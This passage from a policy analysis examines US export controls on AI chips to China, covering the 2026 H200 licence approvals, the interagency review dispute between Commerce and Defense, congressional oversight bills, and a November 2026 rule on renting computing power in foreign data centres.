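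Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the policy in the bureau's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). He argued that controls should change with technology and that these sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

### A review that began after the President had decided

Commerce sent the first H200 applications to State, Energy and Defense in December 2025, before BIS published the rule. The agencies had the usual 30 days to respond. An administration official told Reuters that the review was "not some perfunctory box we are checking".

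Normally, an agency that opposes a sale can appeal through the committees to the President. But the President had publicly promised these sales before the reviewers received the applications, so an appeal to block all H200 sales to China had little chance. Reviewers could still argue about who would get the chips, how many, and on what conditions.

The State Department appears to have delayed Nvidia's chip sales to China. By about early February 2026, Commerce had finished its analysis but State wanted more safeguards, according to Digital Watch's *US security process delays Nvidia chip sales*. Chinese companies held back new orders while they waited to learn the terms. Nvidia later said that review and licensing took more than half a year.

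Defense's role is less clear. Digital Watch names State as the department seeking further safeguards but does not report what Defense recommended. The sales could have been approved whether Defense agreed with conditions, objected and was overruled, or let its 30 days run out. A BIS spokesperson said only that such decisions involve "consultation among multiple U.S. Government agencies".

### What BIS approved

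The government normally keeps licence applications confidential. On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power under ECRA to publish records of the applications for China. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) calls this the most detailed disclosure in the law's history.

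By 11 May 2026, BIS had approved 21 applications covering 879,868 chips, according to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026). Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell 3,444,160 chips. The Washington Post, quoted in Political Wire's *Officials Approved Sale of 580,000 Nvidia Chips to China* (2026), found that almost 580,000 of the approved chips were Nvidia's. The table uses the approvals listed in EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) and counts subsidiaries with their parent companies.

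| Buyer | Main business | Nvidia chips | AMD chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | Messaging, games and cloud computing | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| ByteDance | TikTok and other apps | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Alibaba | Online shopping and cloud computing | 75,000 | None listed |
| DiDi | Ride-hailing | None listed | 75,000 |
| Kuaishou | Video sharing | None listed | 75,000 |
| Baidu | Search and AI | 43,000 | None listed |
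| BYD | Electric cars | 4,000 | None listed |
| Other buyers | | About 308,000 | None |

The number 75,000 appears seven times, which suggests that officials capped each buyer at that many chips per supplier. Tencent and ByteDance could receive twice as many because AMD sold to their subsidiaries. In one application, Nvidia had asked to send Tencent 445,000 H200s.

Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, pointed out that BIS approved only about a quarter of what the companies wanted. "It doesn't sound to me like they're approving everything they got willy nilly," Rasgon told CNBC. The review probably reduced the quantities, but that share is a poor measure of how strict it was, because companies can ask for more than they expect to get and some of the other applications may still have been pending in May.

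The approved quantity was still large, equivalent by TPP to about 430,000 of Nvidia's B200s, which the United States does not allow China to buy. But the volume limit may have prevented the companies from shipping all of it. Before shipping their full shares, Nvidia would have needed to sell about 1.16 million H200s to American customers, and AMD 600,000 of its MI325X, a much less popular chip.

The records also raised doubts about the checks on buyers. According to the committee, every application listed the risk of diversion as "low". Yet Nvidia's applications named two companies, Maginfra and New Matrix, that Mast called "fake". The New York Times had found that they had empty offices and links to companies under national security sanctions. Mast said it would be a "tremendous concern" if BIS had approved any sale involving them, but he did not say that it had.

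### Chinese military companies

Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD are on the Defense Department's list of Chinese military companies, and together they account for 272,000 of the approved chips, or 31 percent. Chris McGuire, a National Security Council official under President Biden, called that share "astonishing" and questioned whether Commerce had seriously reviewed the sales.

Congress ordered the list in section 1260H of the defence authorisation law for fiscal year 2021. It covers companies operating in the United States that the Chinese military owns or controls, and those that contribute to military-civil fusion. Certain ties to China's industry ministry, including research projects, can be enough to qualify a company even if it doesn't make weapons. Tencent called its listing a mistake, and Alibaba denies being a military company.

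Defense added Tencent to the list in January 2025, well before the H200 decision. In October 2025 Deputy Defense Secretary Stephen Feinberg told Congress that Alibaba, Baidu and BYD belonged on it too, as Bloomberg reported the following month. In February 2026 the department posted a list that included all three but withdrew it the same day. The final 2026 list includes them. According to Inquisitr, Bloomberg Law found that Defense added some approved buyers only after BIS had cleared their licences. Since Tencent was already on the list, those buyers must have been among the other three.

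Being on the Defense Department's list does not stop a company from buying American chips. The list's main legal effect is to bar the department from signing contracts with listed companies, which took effect in June 2026. BIS has its own Entity List and its own definition of a "military end user", which covers armed forces, police, intelligence agencies and anyone whose work is intended to support military uses. The January rule excludes military end users but does not mention the Defense Department's list. BIS could therefore approve a sale to Tencent if it judged that Tencent was not a military end user.

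That explains how the approvals could be legal, but it doesn't settle whether they were wise. The Defense Department had publicly found that Tencent helped China's military, and its second-ranking official had reached the same conclusion about three other buyers before Nvidia applied. The department's reviewers presumably raised these findings. If they did, the other agencies either disagreed or decided that license conditions would be enough.

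### Why so few chips arrived

BIS marked the approved licences "Approved, not shipped" in its records of 11 May. In July Kessler told the House committee that shipments had started but that there had been "very few".

Sales then picked up briefly. In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed Hopper chips, the family that includes the H200, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). If each chip cost $25,000 to $30,000, that was 80,000 to 96,000 chips, roughly a sixth of what BIS had approved for Nvidia.

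Beijing was the main obstacle because it restricted imports of the H200 to reduce China's dependence on American technology, even though Chinese companies needed more computing power. Reuters reported in November that several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s, while around 600,000 were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. BIS has treated Hong Kong as part of China since 2020, so under US law those chips had already reached their destination country.

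The Hong Kong figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales. At $25,000 each, 600,000 chips would be worth $15 billion. Nvidia may not yet have counted most of them as sold, or the estimate may be too high.

Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced on 17 November that the company was "no longer shipping" licensed Hopper chips to China. According to the article, Kress gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. It also reports that Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the sales as chief executive, had resigned the week before.

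The halt was Nvidia's decision and did not change US policy. Two days later, Commerce was still defending its H200 licences under the January rule. But Nvidia's forecast for the quarter that includes December 2026 assumes no licensed Hopper sales to China (Betz, 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*).

### The case for selling

Supporters of the sales believe China will keep developing AI whether or not it can buy American chips. If Chinese companies cannot buy from Nvidia, they have to buy from Huawei, which earns more money to spend on research and learns from its customers' complaints. David Sacks, the White House adviser who led the argument inside the administration, said American sales discourage Huawei and other Chinese firms from redoubling their efforts to catch up.

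Software strengthens the case for licensing. Many AI developers use CUDA, Nvidia's programming tools for its own chips. A company that has built its systems around CUDA has to rewrite and retest much of its work to switch to Huawei. A ban forces Chinese companies to do that work now, and once they have, Huawei can offer other countries a complete alternative to American technology. If Chinese companies keep using Nvidia, Washington can still threaten to cut off their supply in a crisis.

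The sales would also help fund American research, because Nvidia has already paid to design the H200 and can put much of the profit from each sale towards newer chips. Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country". American developers can buy the B200, which has more than twice the H200's TPP, and the January rule gives their orders priority. Licensing also gives officials a record of where the chips are supposed to be, which they don't get when chips are smuggled.

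### The case against

Critics argue that computing power is what China needs most. It already has skilled engineers, plenty of data and large supplies of electricity, but controls on chipmaking tools limit how many advanced chips its factories can produce. McGuire called American chips "the one thing holding China back in AI". If Huawei can already sell every AI chip it makes, an H200 in a Chinese data centre adds to China's total computing power rather than replacing a Huawei chip.

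Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, told a House hearing in January 2026 that selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China would "supercharge" the country's military modernisation, according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026). The Chinese military could benefit without owning any chips by using a model that a civilian company had trained on H200s, and American officials would have little chance of finding out.

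Lawmakers and witnesses at the hearing played down fears that China was about to take the lead but still warned against giving it more access to advanced chips, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026). A week later, the House committee approved a bill to give Congress a say over such sales, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia's China Win* (2026).

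Critics also doubt that the US can make China dependent on American chips against its will. They argue that Beijing can import enough chips to cover a shortage, protect Huawei's market share, and stop buying when Chinese factories catch up.

The two sides disagree most over whether selling an American chip to China takes a sale away from Huawei. As long as Huawei lacks the factory capacity to meet demand, the critics are probably right that most American chips add to China's computing power. The administration's argument becomes stronger if Huawei can make more chips than Chinese customers want to buy, because Nvidia's sales would then reduce Huawei's revenue.

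So far, Beijing's behaviour has counted against the administration's plan. Chinese companies wanted the H200, but their government kept most of the approved chips out because it did not want the companies to depend on American suppliers. Its caution suggests that dependence would give Washington leverage, but also that Beijing will not allow much dependence. Beijing's behaviour also casts doubt on the critics' position, since it would be strange to leave so many H200s in Hong Kong if they were as decisive for China's military as Pottinger believes.

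## Does the Defense Department have too little say?

The Defense Department can review any application for a dual-use licence, but it cannot stop a sale unless it persuades the Operating Committee's chair, enough of the other agencies, or the President. Stephen Coonen, who spent nearly 14 years at DTSA and was its senior foreign affairs adviser for China, believes this has let China buy technology its military needs. He resigned in 2021 in protest at what he called BIS's "willful blindness", according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS 'Completely Failing' to Stop Sensitive Tech Exports to China* (2023). Officials who ran the process at Commerce reply that it works well, and that critics who dislike the results should try to change the rules.

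### Coonen's case

Coonen's basic objection is that American officials cannot tell what happens to technology once it reaches China. In *The Wire China* he gives the example of carbon fibre, which he reviewed at the Defense Department. The Chinese buyers said they would make golf clubs and brake pads, but the same material goes into the nose cones of intercontinental missiles. China's government can order a company to hand the fibre over, and it limits American inspections. Coonen (2023) therefore argues in *Emerging Technology and the Failure of US Export Control Policies* that officials should refuse most dual-use licences for China until inspectors can check how buyers use the goods.

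Commerce instead puts the burden of proof on officials who want to refuse a licence. Thea Kendler, then the assistant secretary in charge of BIS's licensing, told Congress that officials refuse a licence when they have evidence of a substantial risk of diversion (*Statement of Thea D. Rozman Kendler*, 2023). Under that standard, the golf club maker gets its carbon fibre unless officials have evidence of such a risk. Government auditors described much the same disagreement between Commerce and Defense in 1986.

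Coonen also describes how a strict policy can loosen without anyone deciding to change it. Once officials approve one sale to China, other exporters cite it as a precedent, and officials then find it very hard to refuse a similar sale. Companies then apply to sell something slightly more capable, which sets a new precedent if approved. BIS sometimes removes the conditions that Defense attached to a licence, which makes the next sale even easier.

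He thinks the classification of new products, where Defense has no right of appeal, is an even bigger problem. A 2023 report by the Republican majority on the House Foreign Affairs Committee cites officials who said BIS routinely ignored other agencies' advice. It also notes that BIS had no export controls on GPUs for China until October 2022. In 2020 Lam Research, which makes advanced chipmaking tools, told investors that it needed no licences for any of its sales to China. Defense had no applications to review for products that didn't need a licence.

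WTTL's *McCaul Report Calls for Export Control Reform* points out that the committee's report draws extensively on Coonen's work, so the report is not independent support for him. But the point about classification does not depend on his testimony, because the law gives Defense no appeal.

Coonen also blames his own department. He says its leaders did not push back when BIS removed conditions, and that they themselves cited precedents to justify approvals. According to his author's note in The Wire China, he resigned over the Defense Department's "repeated failures" to defend national security in these decisions. If he is right, giving Defense more votes would achieve little unless its leaders were more willing to use them.

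### What an approval rate can and cannot show

Coonen's best-known figure is that BIS approved 91 percent of applications to export militarily useful technology to China in 2022. He told a House hearing that the bureau would "rubber stamp" applications unless it had specific signs of diversion, according to the Coalition for Prosperous America's *Biden's China Bans*.

Other official approval rates for the same period are much lower. Kendler counted 5,064 applications for China in 2022 and said officials refused or returned without action about 26 percent, which leaves about 74 percent approved. Reuters reported an approval rate of 69.9 percent for fiscal year 2022. Coonen's figure probably leaves out returned applications, and it may cover a narrower range of goods. Returned applications are hard to classify because some are only missing a document, but the exporter still cannot ship.

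Wolf (2023) argues in *Kevin Wolf Testimony Before the House Foreign Affairs Oversight and Accountability Subcommittee* that even an agreed figure would be a poor measure of how strict the reviewers are, because companies choose when to apply. Wolf, who held Kendler's post under President Obama and is now a trade lawyer, says companies rarely spend money on applications they expect officials to refuse, so approval rates will always be high.

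Suppose American companies are considering 1,000 sales to China, 500 of which would be dangerous. Under a strict policy, the companies expect refusals and drop 450 of the dangerous sales. They apply for licenses for the other 550. Officials approve the 500 harmless sales and refuse the 50 dangerous ones, so the approval rate is 91 percent.

Now suppose the policy is lax. The companies apply for all 1,000 sales, and officials refuse only 90 of the dangerous ones. The approval rate is again 91 percent, but 410 dangerous sales go ahead.

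Coonen calls this argument a red herring. He agrees that nobody applies for a licence that is certain to be refused, but says companies told Defense officials that they would apply for whatever the law allowed and leave it to the government to say no. That may well be true of borderline sales, where companies cannot predict the government's decision.

Kendler offers some evidence that companies hold back from applying. Applications for China fell by 26.2 percent between 2021 and 2022, although this could also be because Chinese customers ordered less. Reviewers took an average of about 90 days on an application for China, compared with 43 days for other countries, which makes it unlikely that they were approving applications without scrutiny.

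A change in the approval rate can be more informative than its level if the rules and the mix of applications stay similar. Tom's Hardware reports that the rate for China fell from 95 percent in 2020 to 88 percent in 2021. Wolf suggests that officials are being stricter than the published policy when the rate drops below 90 percent and they return more applications. By that test, reviewers were already stricter with China than the rules required.

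The House committee found that the Export Administration Regulations had a "general policy of approval" for many items controlled for national security reasons when sold to civilian buyers in China. As of August 2021, officials were approving more than 95 percent of such requests. Reviewers following that policy would have had a high approval rate however carefully they worked. The rate also leaves out sales that need no licence, which in 2020 made up nearly 98 percent of exports to China of items on the Commerce Control List.

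A better test would be whether the licensed goods ended up with the Chinese military. Wolf told Congress that BIS lacked the resources to evaluate properly whether any of its controls worked.

### How often does the chair overrule the agencies?

In an article for Bass, Berry & Sims, former Operating Committee chair Mi-Yong Kim disputes that Commerce routinely ignored Defense, saying that the vast majority of recent decisions followed unanimous recommendations. When the chair did go against Defense, Kim writes, Defense's recommendation lacked factual support or did not meet the legal standard for refusing a license.

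BIS gave the House committee figures that partly test this claim.

| Fiscal year | Cases at the Operating Committee | Agencies disagreed | Approved despite disagreement | Chair went against the majority | Appealed to the ACEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 336 | 112 | 66 | 18 | 17 |
| 2018 | 326 | 121 | 66 | 19 | 26 |
| 2019 | 380 | 179 | 123 | 23 | 18 |
| Total | 1,042 | 412 | 255 | 60 | 61 |

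The agencies agreed in about 60 percent of these cases, and in only 53 percent by 2019. Neither figure is a vast majority, though Kim may have been referring to later years.

The chair went against the majority 60 times in three years, or in about 6 percent of cases. The House committee worries that Commerce abused its position, since it supplies both the chair and one of the four members. But the figures do not show which agencies were overruled, or whether the chair approved or refused the sales. The chair also refused 141 applications on which the agencies disagreed, and Defense presumably wanted many of those refusals.

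Agencies appealed only 61 cases, so they accepted most of the decisions they had opposed. This fits Coonen's complaint that Defense's leaders did not press hard enough. Another explanation, from the committee, is that five days is too short to prepare an appeal in a complicated case. Defense may also have expected to lose the vote.

### Missing information and missing conditions

GAO's June 2025 audit supports some of Defense's complaints about how BIS treats the other agencies. The agencies work in separate classified and unclassified systems, and reviewers sometimes lack BIS's reports on foreign buyers. Officials admitted that recommending that a license be refused in order to get this information wastes time and staff.

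The Defense Department shares responsibility for these problems with BIS. BIS told GAO that it could change its own system so that documents pass automatically to USXPORTS, the system the reviewers use. But the Defense Department owns USXPORTS and would have to make any improvements to it.

The argument over licence conditions goes back to a memorandum that BIS sent the agencies in November 2014. BIS relied on the memorandum when it removed conditions it considered redundant or irrelevant from five of the seven licences Defense had identified. BIS said it did impose conditions on the other two.

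Defense officials replied that leaders of both agencies had agreed the memorandum did not let BIS remove conditions without consulting anyone. They also called the memorandum outdated and were unsure whether the other agencies had ever accepted it. BIS said it had agreed in 2023 to send such disagreements through the dispute process instead. GAO doubted this would solve the problem, because the Operating Committee had agreed to the conditions on all seven licences before BIS removed them.

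Seven is a very small share of the tens of thousands of licences that BIS processes each year. But Defense officials found these seven by chance, so nobody outside BIS knows how many others there are.

Commerce accepted all four of GAO's recommendations, including giving reviewers access to all relevant information and agreeing on written guidance for conditions, but it has apparently not carried them out. In December 2025 it told GAO that it did not plan to respond further, and GAO still lists them all as open.

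### Huawei and the cost of a vague policy

BIS put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019 and SMIC, China's largest chip foundry, in December 2020. Exporters then needed licences to sell them ordinary technology, but Kim says the rules did not make clear which licences officials should grant. In August 2020 BIS extended its control to tens of billions of dollars' worth of foreign-made products for Huawei. It also widened the rules on military buyers that year.

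Reviewers then had to work out the policy one application at a time. Cases at the Operating Committee rose from 380 in fiscal year 2019 to 568 in fiscal year 2021, and appeals to the ACEP rose from 18 to 80. Kim says some of those decisions set precedents and others did not, so even an experienced official could not predict the outcome of the next application.

BIS approved licences worth $60 billion for sales to Huawei and $40 billion for sales to SMIC between November 2020 and April 2021, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. These figures are for permitted sales, and actual sales may have been much lower. The presumption of denial covered only some products, such as those that could support Huawei's 5G business. Many of the approvals may therefore have followed the written policy, though they surprised people who thought the Entity List amounted to a ban.

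Defense sometimes favoured approval. The committee describes an application to sell controlled technology to a company that BIS had put on the Entity List for its role in the repression in Xinjiang. Commerce and Defense supported the sale because it had nothing to do with the reason for the listing. The State Department objected, but BIS issued the licence.

The Huawei cases support Kim's and Wolf's argument that clear rules matter more than who votes. But their advice to seek a rule change is less useful to Defense, because Commerce writes the rules. Coonen says Commerce must agree to any new control the United States adopts on its own, and very rarely does. A proposed addition to the Entity List also needs Commerce's cooperation, because only the Commerce official who chairs the committee can call a vote on it.

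### Changing who decides

The House committee's report recommended that the Operating Committee decide every case by majority vote. Coonen would also treat a tie as a refusal and allow no appeal from a majority vote to refuse.

Majority voting would be a modest change. It would have altered about 20 decisions a year in the three years covered by BIS's figures. Agencies in the majority can already appeal to the ACEP, which decides by majority vote, so the reform would mainly save them the trouble of appealing. It could also hurt Defense in cases where the chair now sides with it against the other three agencies. Coonen's rule on ties would matter more, because Defense would need only one ally to block any sale.

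A Defense veto would be simpler, and Defense would be clearly responsible for the result. Wolf argues against giving any single agency a veto or the power to issue licences alone. If outside pressure improperly influenced one agency, he says, the others could still stop a bad licence. This is a good argument against letting one agency approve sales alone, but a weaker one against a veto, which could only block them. The main drawback of a veto is that Defense could refuse harmless sales without having to persuade anyone.

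Coonen thinks the economic cost of refusing more sales would be small. Licensed exports of militarily useful technology to China came to $1.1 billion in 2022, or 0.7 percent of US exports there. That estimate is now out of date, because the roughly 580,000 Nvidia chips that BIS approved for China by May 2026 would be worth about $14.5 billion at $25,000 each.

Other critics think BIS is in the wrong department. Nazak Nikakhtar, a former acting head of the bureau, believes it sees itself more as an export promotion agency than a security regulator. Current and former officers told the House committee's staff that BIS struggles with its security role because Commerce exists to increase exports.

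Moving BIS might change that culture, but it would not by itself change the rules that reviewers apply. Wolf points out that the State Department also approves most of the munitions applications it receives, because companies rarely apply for sales it is likely to refuse. The Pentagon also has commercial aims, since DTSA now answers to an official with goals for increasing arms sales. Wolf would rather give BIS more money. At the 2023 hearing he asked for at least double its budget, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs More Resources, 'Culture Shift,' House Subcommittee Hears* (2023). Coonen replies that no amount of money will help while China limits inspections.

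### When the White House decides first

These proposals assume that the reviewing agencies make the important decisions. The House Foreign Affairs Committee observed in 2023 that the White House had begun to take more control of BIS under both Trump and Biden, and welcomed the change because it expected stricter controls.

Since then, presidential control has also led to looser export controls. President Trump announced the H200 sales before the reviewing agencies had received the applications. Senators now take their objections directly to the President. When Trump met Xi in September 2026, Senate Democrats held a news conference to press Trump over his dealings with Xi, as Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reported.

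Even with a veto, the Defense Department probably couldn't do much to stop a sale the President has already promised, because the Secretary of Defense works for the President. The agencies can still try to influence the terms, as the State Department did with the H200 sales.

There is less evidence that decisions have moved to the Treasury Department. Treasury has no vote on Commerce licences, although it could influence them through trade talks with China. The people publicly associated with the H20 and H200 decisions were Trump, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and David Sacks of the White House.

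### Should Congress review chip sales?

Congress can limit what a president approves. The AI OVERWATCH Act, in the version the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in January 2026, would treat exports of advanced AI chips to China much like large arms sales. Congress would probably block few sales, because the President could veto its resolutions, but members would learn about sales in time to object. The public saw the records of the H200 approvals only in November 2026, at least six months after BIS made the decisions.

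The bill has since become part of the annual defence bill. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) says it would block sales of Blackwell-calibre chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. Such a ban would bind the President more tightly than a review. But the H200 belongs to an older generation than Blackwell, so the ban might not cover it, and BIS and the reviewing agencies would still decide on its sales.

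The House passed an earlier version of the defence bill by only 216 votes to 212 in July (Williams, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, 2026). Support for the chip measures grew after 3 December, when senators questioned Jensen Huang, who had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November and then returned to the job. Senator Jim Banks, the bill's main Senate sponsor, called the session the most bipartisan hearing he had ever taken part in (IANS, *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now*, 2026). Banks now calls the bill "SI Overwatch".

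As of 9 December, the AI OVERWATCH Act was in the House's final version of the defence bill but was not yet law. The Business Times expected Congress to pass the bill within days. The bill also contained the Chip Security Act, which deals with diversion, and the MATCH Act, which deals with chipmaking tools.

The GAIN AI Act, which has not become law, would have required chipmakers to offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China. Nvidia lobbied against it in 2025 with White House support, and Congress removed it from that year's defense bill. BIS's January 2026 rule has a similar aim. It requires exporters to show that sales to China will not delay American orders, but BIS can change the rule without Congress's approval.

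The Export Dispute Resolution Act, which would have the Operating Committee decide more often by majority vote, is not among the three export control bills that The Business Times lists in the defence package. Congress may therefore restrict the most powerful chips before it changes how the agencies settle disputes over the rest.

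## How do the controls reach data centres in other countries?

A Chinese company that cannot buy an AI chip may be able to rent one abroad. It sends its data and software over the internet to a data centre in, say, Malaysia, which runs the calculations and returns the results. The company uses the chips without owning them or bringing them into China.

For years BIS held that supplying computing capacity over a network was not subject to the EAR. It issued an opinion to that effect in January 2009 and took the same position in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). An export involves shipping or transmitting a controlled item, but someone who rents a chip gets only the results of its calculations. Similarly, BIS held that foreigners could use a program on an American server without an export taking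 place, as long as they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

These opinions mattered much more once BIS began restricting AI chips in 2022, because a developer can train a model on hardware it does not own. By 2026, large data centres in Malaysia had become a key source of Nvidia computing power for China's leading AI companies, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation that Michael Parekh summarised in a November newsletter. Parekh argues that most of what the newspaper described was a system the US government had chosen.

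### The AI Diffusion Rule

In its last week in office, the Biden administration tried to deal with foreign data centres. Its AI Diffusion Rule, published on 15 January 2025, required a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, but relaxed that requirement by different amounts for three tiers of countries.

| Tier | Countries | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| First | The United States and 18 allies and partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan | Few limits for companies with headquarters there |
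| Second | Most of the world, including Israel, Poland, Singapore and Switzerland | A cap on each country's imports of computing power |
| Third | China, the rest of Country Group D:5, and Macau | Presumption of denial |

The cap for a second-tier country was 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H200s. Orders of up to 26.9 million TPP per company per year, about 1,700 H200s, did not count towards it. Data centre companies could exceed the cap if BIS approved them as secure operators. An American cloud company with the widest form of approval still had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States and could put no more than 7 percent in any one second-tier country.

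The rule also controlled model weights, which are a trained model's parameters. Anyone who copies them gets the trained model without needing the chips used to train it. The control covered the most powerful models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, unless their developers had published the weights. Companies storing controlled weights abroad would have had to meet security conditions.

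Nvidia objected that the rule would regulate ordinary commercial computing around the world. The European Commission disliked that it put ten EU members in the first tier and 17 in the second. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, warned that second-tier countries would turn to Chinese suppliers if they could not count on American ones. The rule's supporters had a reasonable answer to some of these objections, since a cap is easier to check than a promise about who will use the chips. But the cap applied to a Polish hospital's supplier as well as to data centres filled with Chinese customers.

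On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. The bureau also warned that existing rules could require a licence if a supplier knew that a foreign cloud company would use its chips to train a Chinese customer's model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The warning did not cover ordinary commercial training for a Chinese company.

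### Gulf agreements and export packages

The Trump administration then preferred to negotiate with countries one at a time. During Trump's visit to the Gulf in May 2025, the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced plans for an AI campus in Abu Dhabi that could eventually draw five gigawatts of power. Reuters reported that a preliminary agreement would let the Emirates import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth of them for the Emirati company G42 and the rest for American companies building data centres there. A year's imports would have been about ten times the number of H200s that the Diffusion Rule's national cap allowed through 2027.

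The agreements did not remove the need for licences, because BIS restricts AI chip exports to both the Emirates and Saudi Arabia over missile concerns. In November 2025 Commerce authorised sales of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or the equivalent, to G42 and the same number to Humain, a Saudi state-backed company. Both buyers had to meet security and reporting requirements. Negotiating country by country lets Washington ask for specific safeguards, or for investment in the United States, but it also makes a data centre company's access to chips depend partly on its government's relations with the White House.

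In July 2025 Trump also ordered Commerce to set up a programme to promote American AI exports. Groups of companies propose packages that combine chips, data systems, models, security and applications, and the government supports the packages it selects with financing and diplomacy. Commerce must consult Defense, State and Energy when it evaluates proposals, and companies must still comply with the export controls. The administration wants other countries to build on American technology before Chinese suppliers can offer an alternative, and it makes a similar argument for selling the H200 to China.

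### Were foreign subsidiaries ever exempt?

A Chinese company can also set up a subsidiary abroad and have it buy the chips. BIS had apparently closed this route in October 2023, when it required licences for companies headquartered in China, wherever they took delivery. The Diffusion Rule then replaced the earlier licence requirements with a worldwide one, which BIS never enforced. Morrison Foerster describes a "lack of clarity" afterwards about which parts of the rule remained valid, including those that wrote older guidance into the regulations.

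On 31 May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued guidance on the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, which led to a dispute over whether it was closing a gap or repeating a requirement that had never lapsed. BIS wrote in its November rule that a licence was already required for any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country. The answer affects whether a company that sold chips to a Chinese firm's Malaysian subsidiary without a licence in late 2025 broke the law. Morrison Foerster calls the November rule's claims about the legality of some earlier data centre projects "significant but contestable".

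### The November 2026 rule

BIS issued an interim final rule on 16 November 2026 that finally dealt with renting. The rule took effect on 19 November, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027. It also formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights.

The new rule controls a chip's delivery according to what the data centre will do with it. It leaves the 2009 opinion partly in place, because BIS does not say that letting someone use a chip remotely is an export. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that gives a company headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau access to more than 12,000,000 TPP. This includes access through an intermediary and access by a subsidiary whose ultimate parent is in one of those places. Under the EAR, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a supplier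 cannot avoid the requirement by not asking.

To convert the threshold into chips, divide it by the TPP of one chip:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H200s

For the B200, with a TPP of 36,000, the result is about 333. Suppose a German operator owns 4,000 H200s and rents 500 of them to a Chinese app company. Those 500 chips total 7.9 million TPP, so the operator needs no licence under the new rule. If the customer later wants 800, the total rises to 12.7 million and the operator needs a licence. Although the chips are already in Germany, the change of use counts as an in-country transfer.

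Chips at different sites count together toward the threshold if the sites are "linked", meaning they share resources and work as a unified whole over a network. The operator therefore cannot avoid the threshold by giving the customer 500 chips in Frankfurt and 400 at a linked site in Warsaw. Unlinked sites count separately. Counting linked sites together makes it harder to assemble a large training system, which needs its chips to exchange data constantly, but a company answering users' questions with a finished model can spread the work over many unlinked sites. Morrison Foerster recommends that companies consider commenting on the threshold and on how BIS adds up computing power across sites.

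The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model in 2024 took about 2.8 million hours of computing on H800 chips, which calculate about as fast as the H200. At that rate, 758 H200s could train the same model in roughly five months. The leading models of late 2026 need far more computing power, so the threshold is probably low enough to hinder a company trying to train one abroad, while still allowing smaller models and ordinary business use.

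Renting chips abroad is easier to license than buying them. A Chinese company that wants H200s for its own data centre in Malaysia faces a presumption of denial. If it rents the same chips from a Malaysian operator, BIS will review the application case by case, with no presumption either way.

The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose which products or videos to show someone. BIS argues that these do not pose the same threat. That is probably true of the systems themselves, but a GPU used to rank videos could later be used to train a language model. An operator relying on the exemption will need a way to know what its customer is running, and many cloud companies promise customers that they will not monitor this.

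Data centres, foundries and chip exporters must also investigate their customers, including whether anyone in D:5 or Macau directly or indirectly owns or controls them. Morrison Foerster adds that companies cannot rely on the usual exemption for foreign products with little controlled US content. A few American chips inside a much larger foreign system therefore remain subject to the rule.

Data centres that were already supplying Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Licences took an average of 62 days in 2025, and exporters report much longer waits for some China-related cases, so an operator that applies promptly could still have to choose in February between cutting off a customer and risking its future supply of chips.

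### Licences for five more countries

Under the rule's second main requirement, exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever will use them. BIS considers these countries to have a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. A Malaysian hospital that wants its own AI server may need its supplier to obtain a licence, even if the hospital has no connection with China.

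Companies headquartered in the United States, or with an ultimate parent there, are exempt from the five-country requirement if exporters report the shipments. The reports are monthly, according to Stan (2026) in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Johor without waiting for BIS approval, while a Malaysian or Japanese competitor has to apply. Officials may trust American owners more because they are easier to investigate and punish, but the exemption also gives those owners a commercial advantage. The exemption does not let them rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, because the data centre requirement still applies.

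BIS can add countries to the list, and says it will watch for governments that tolerate evasion. Their countries could face restrictions on exports to the United States or a lower status in the US export control system. Companies involved in the evasion could end up on the Entity List.

### Defense's place in the new rule

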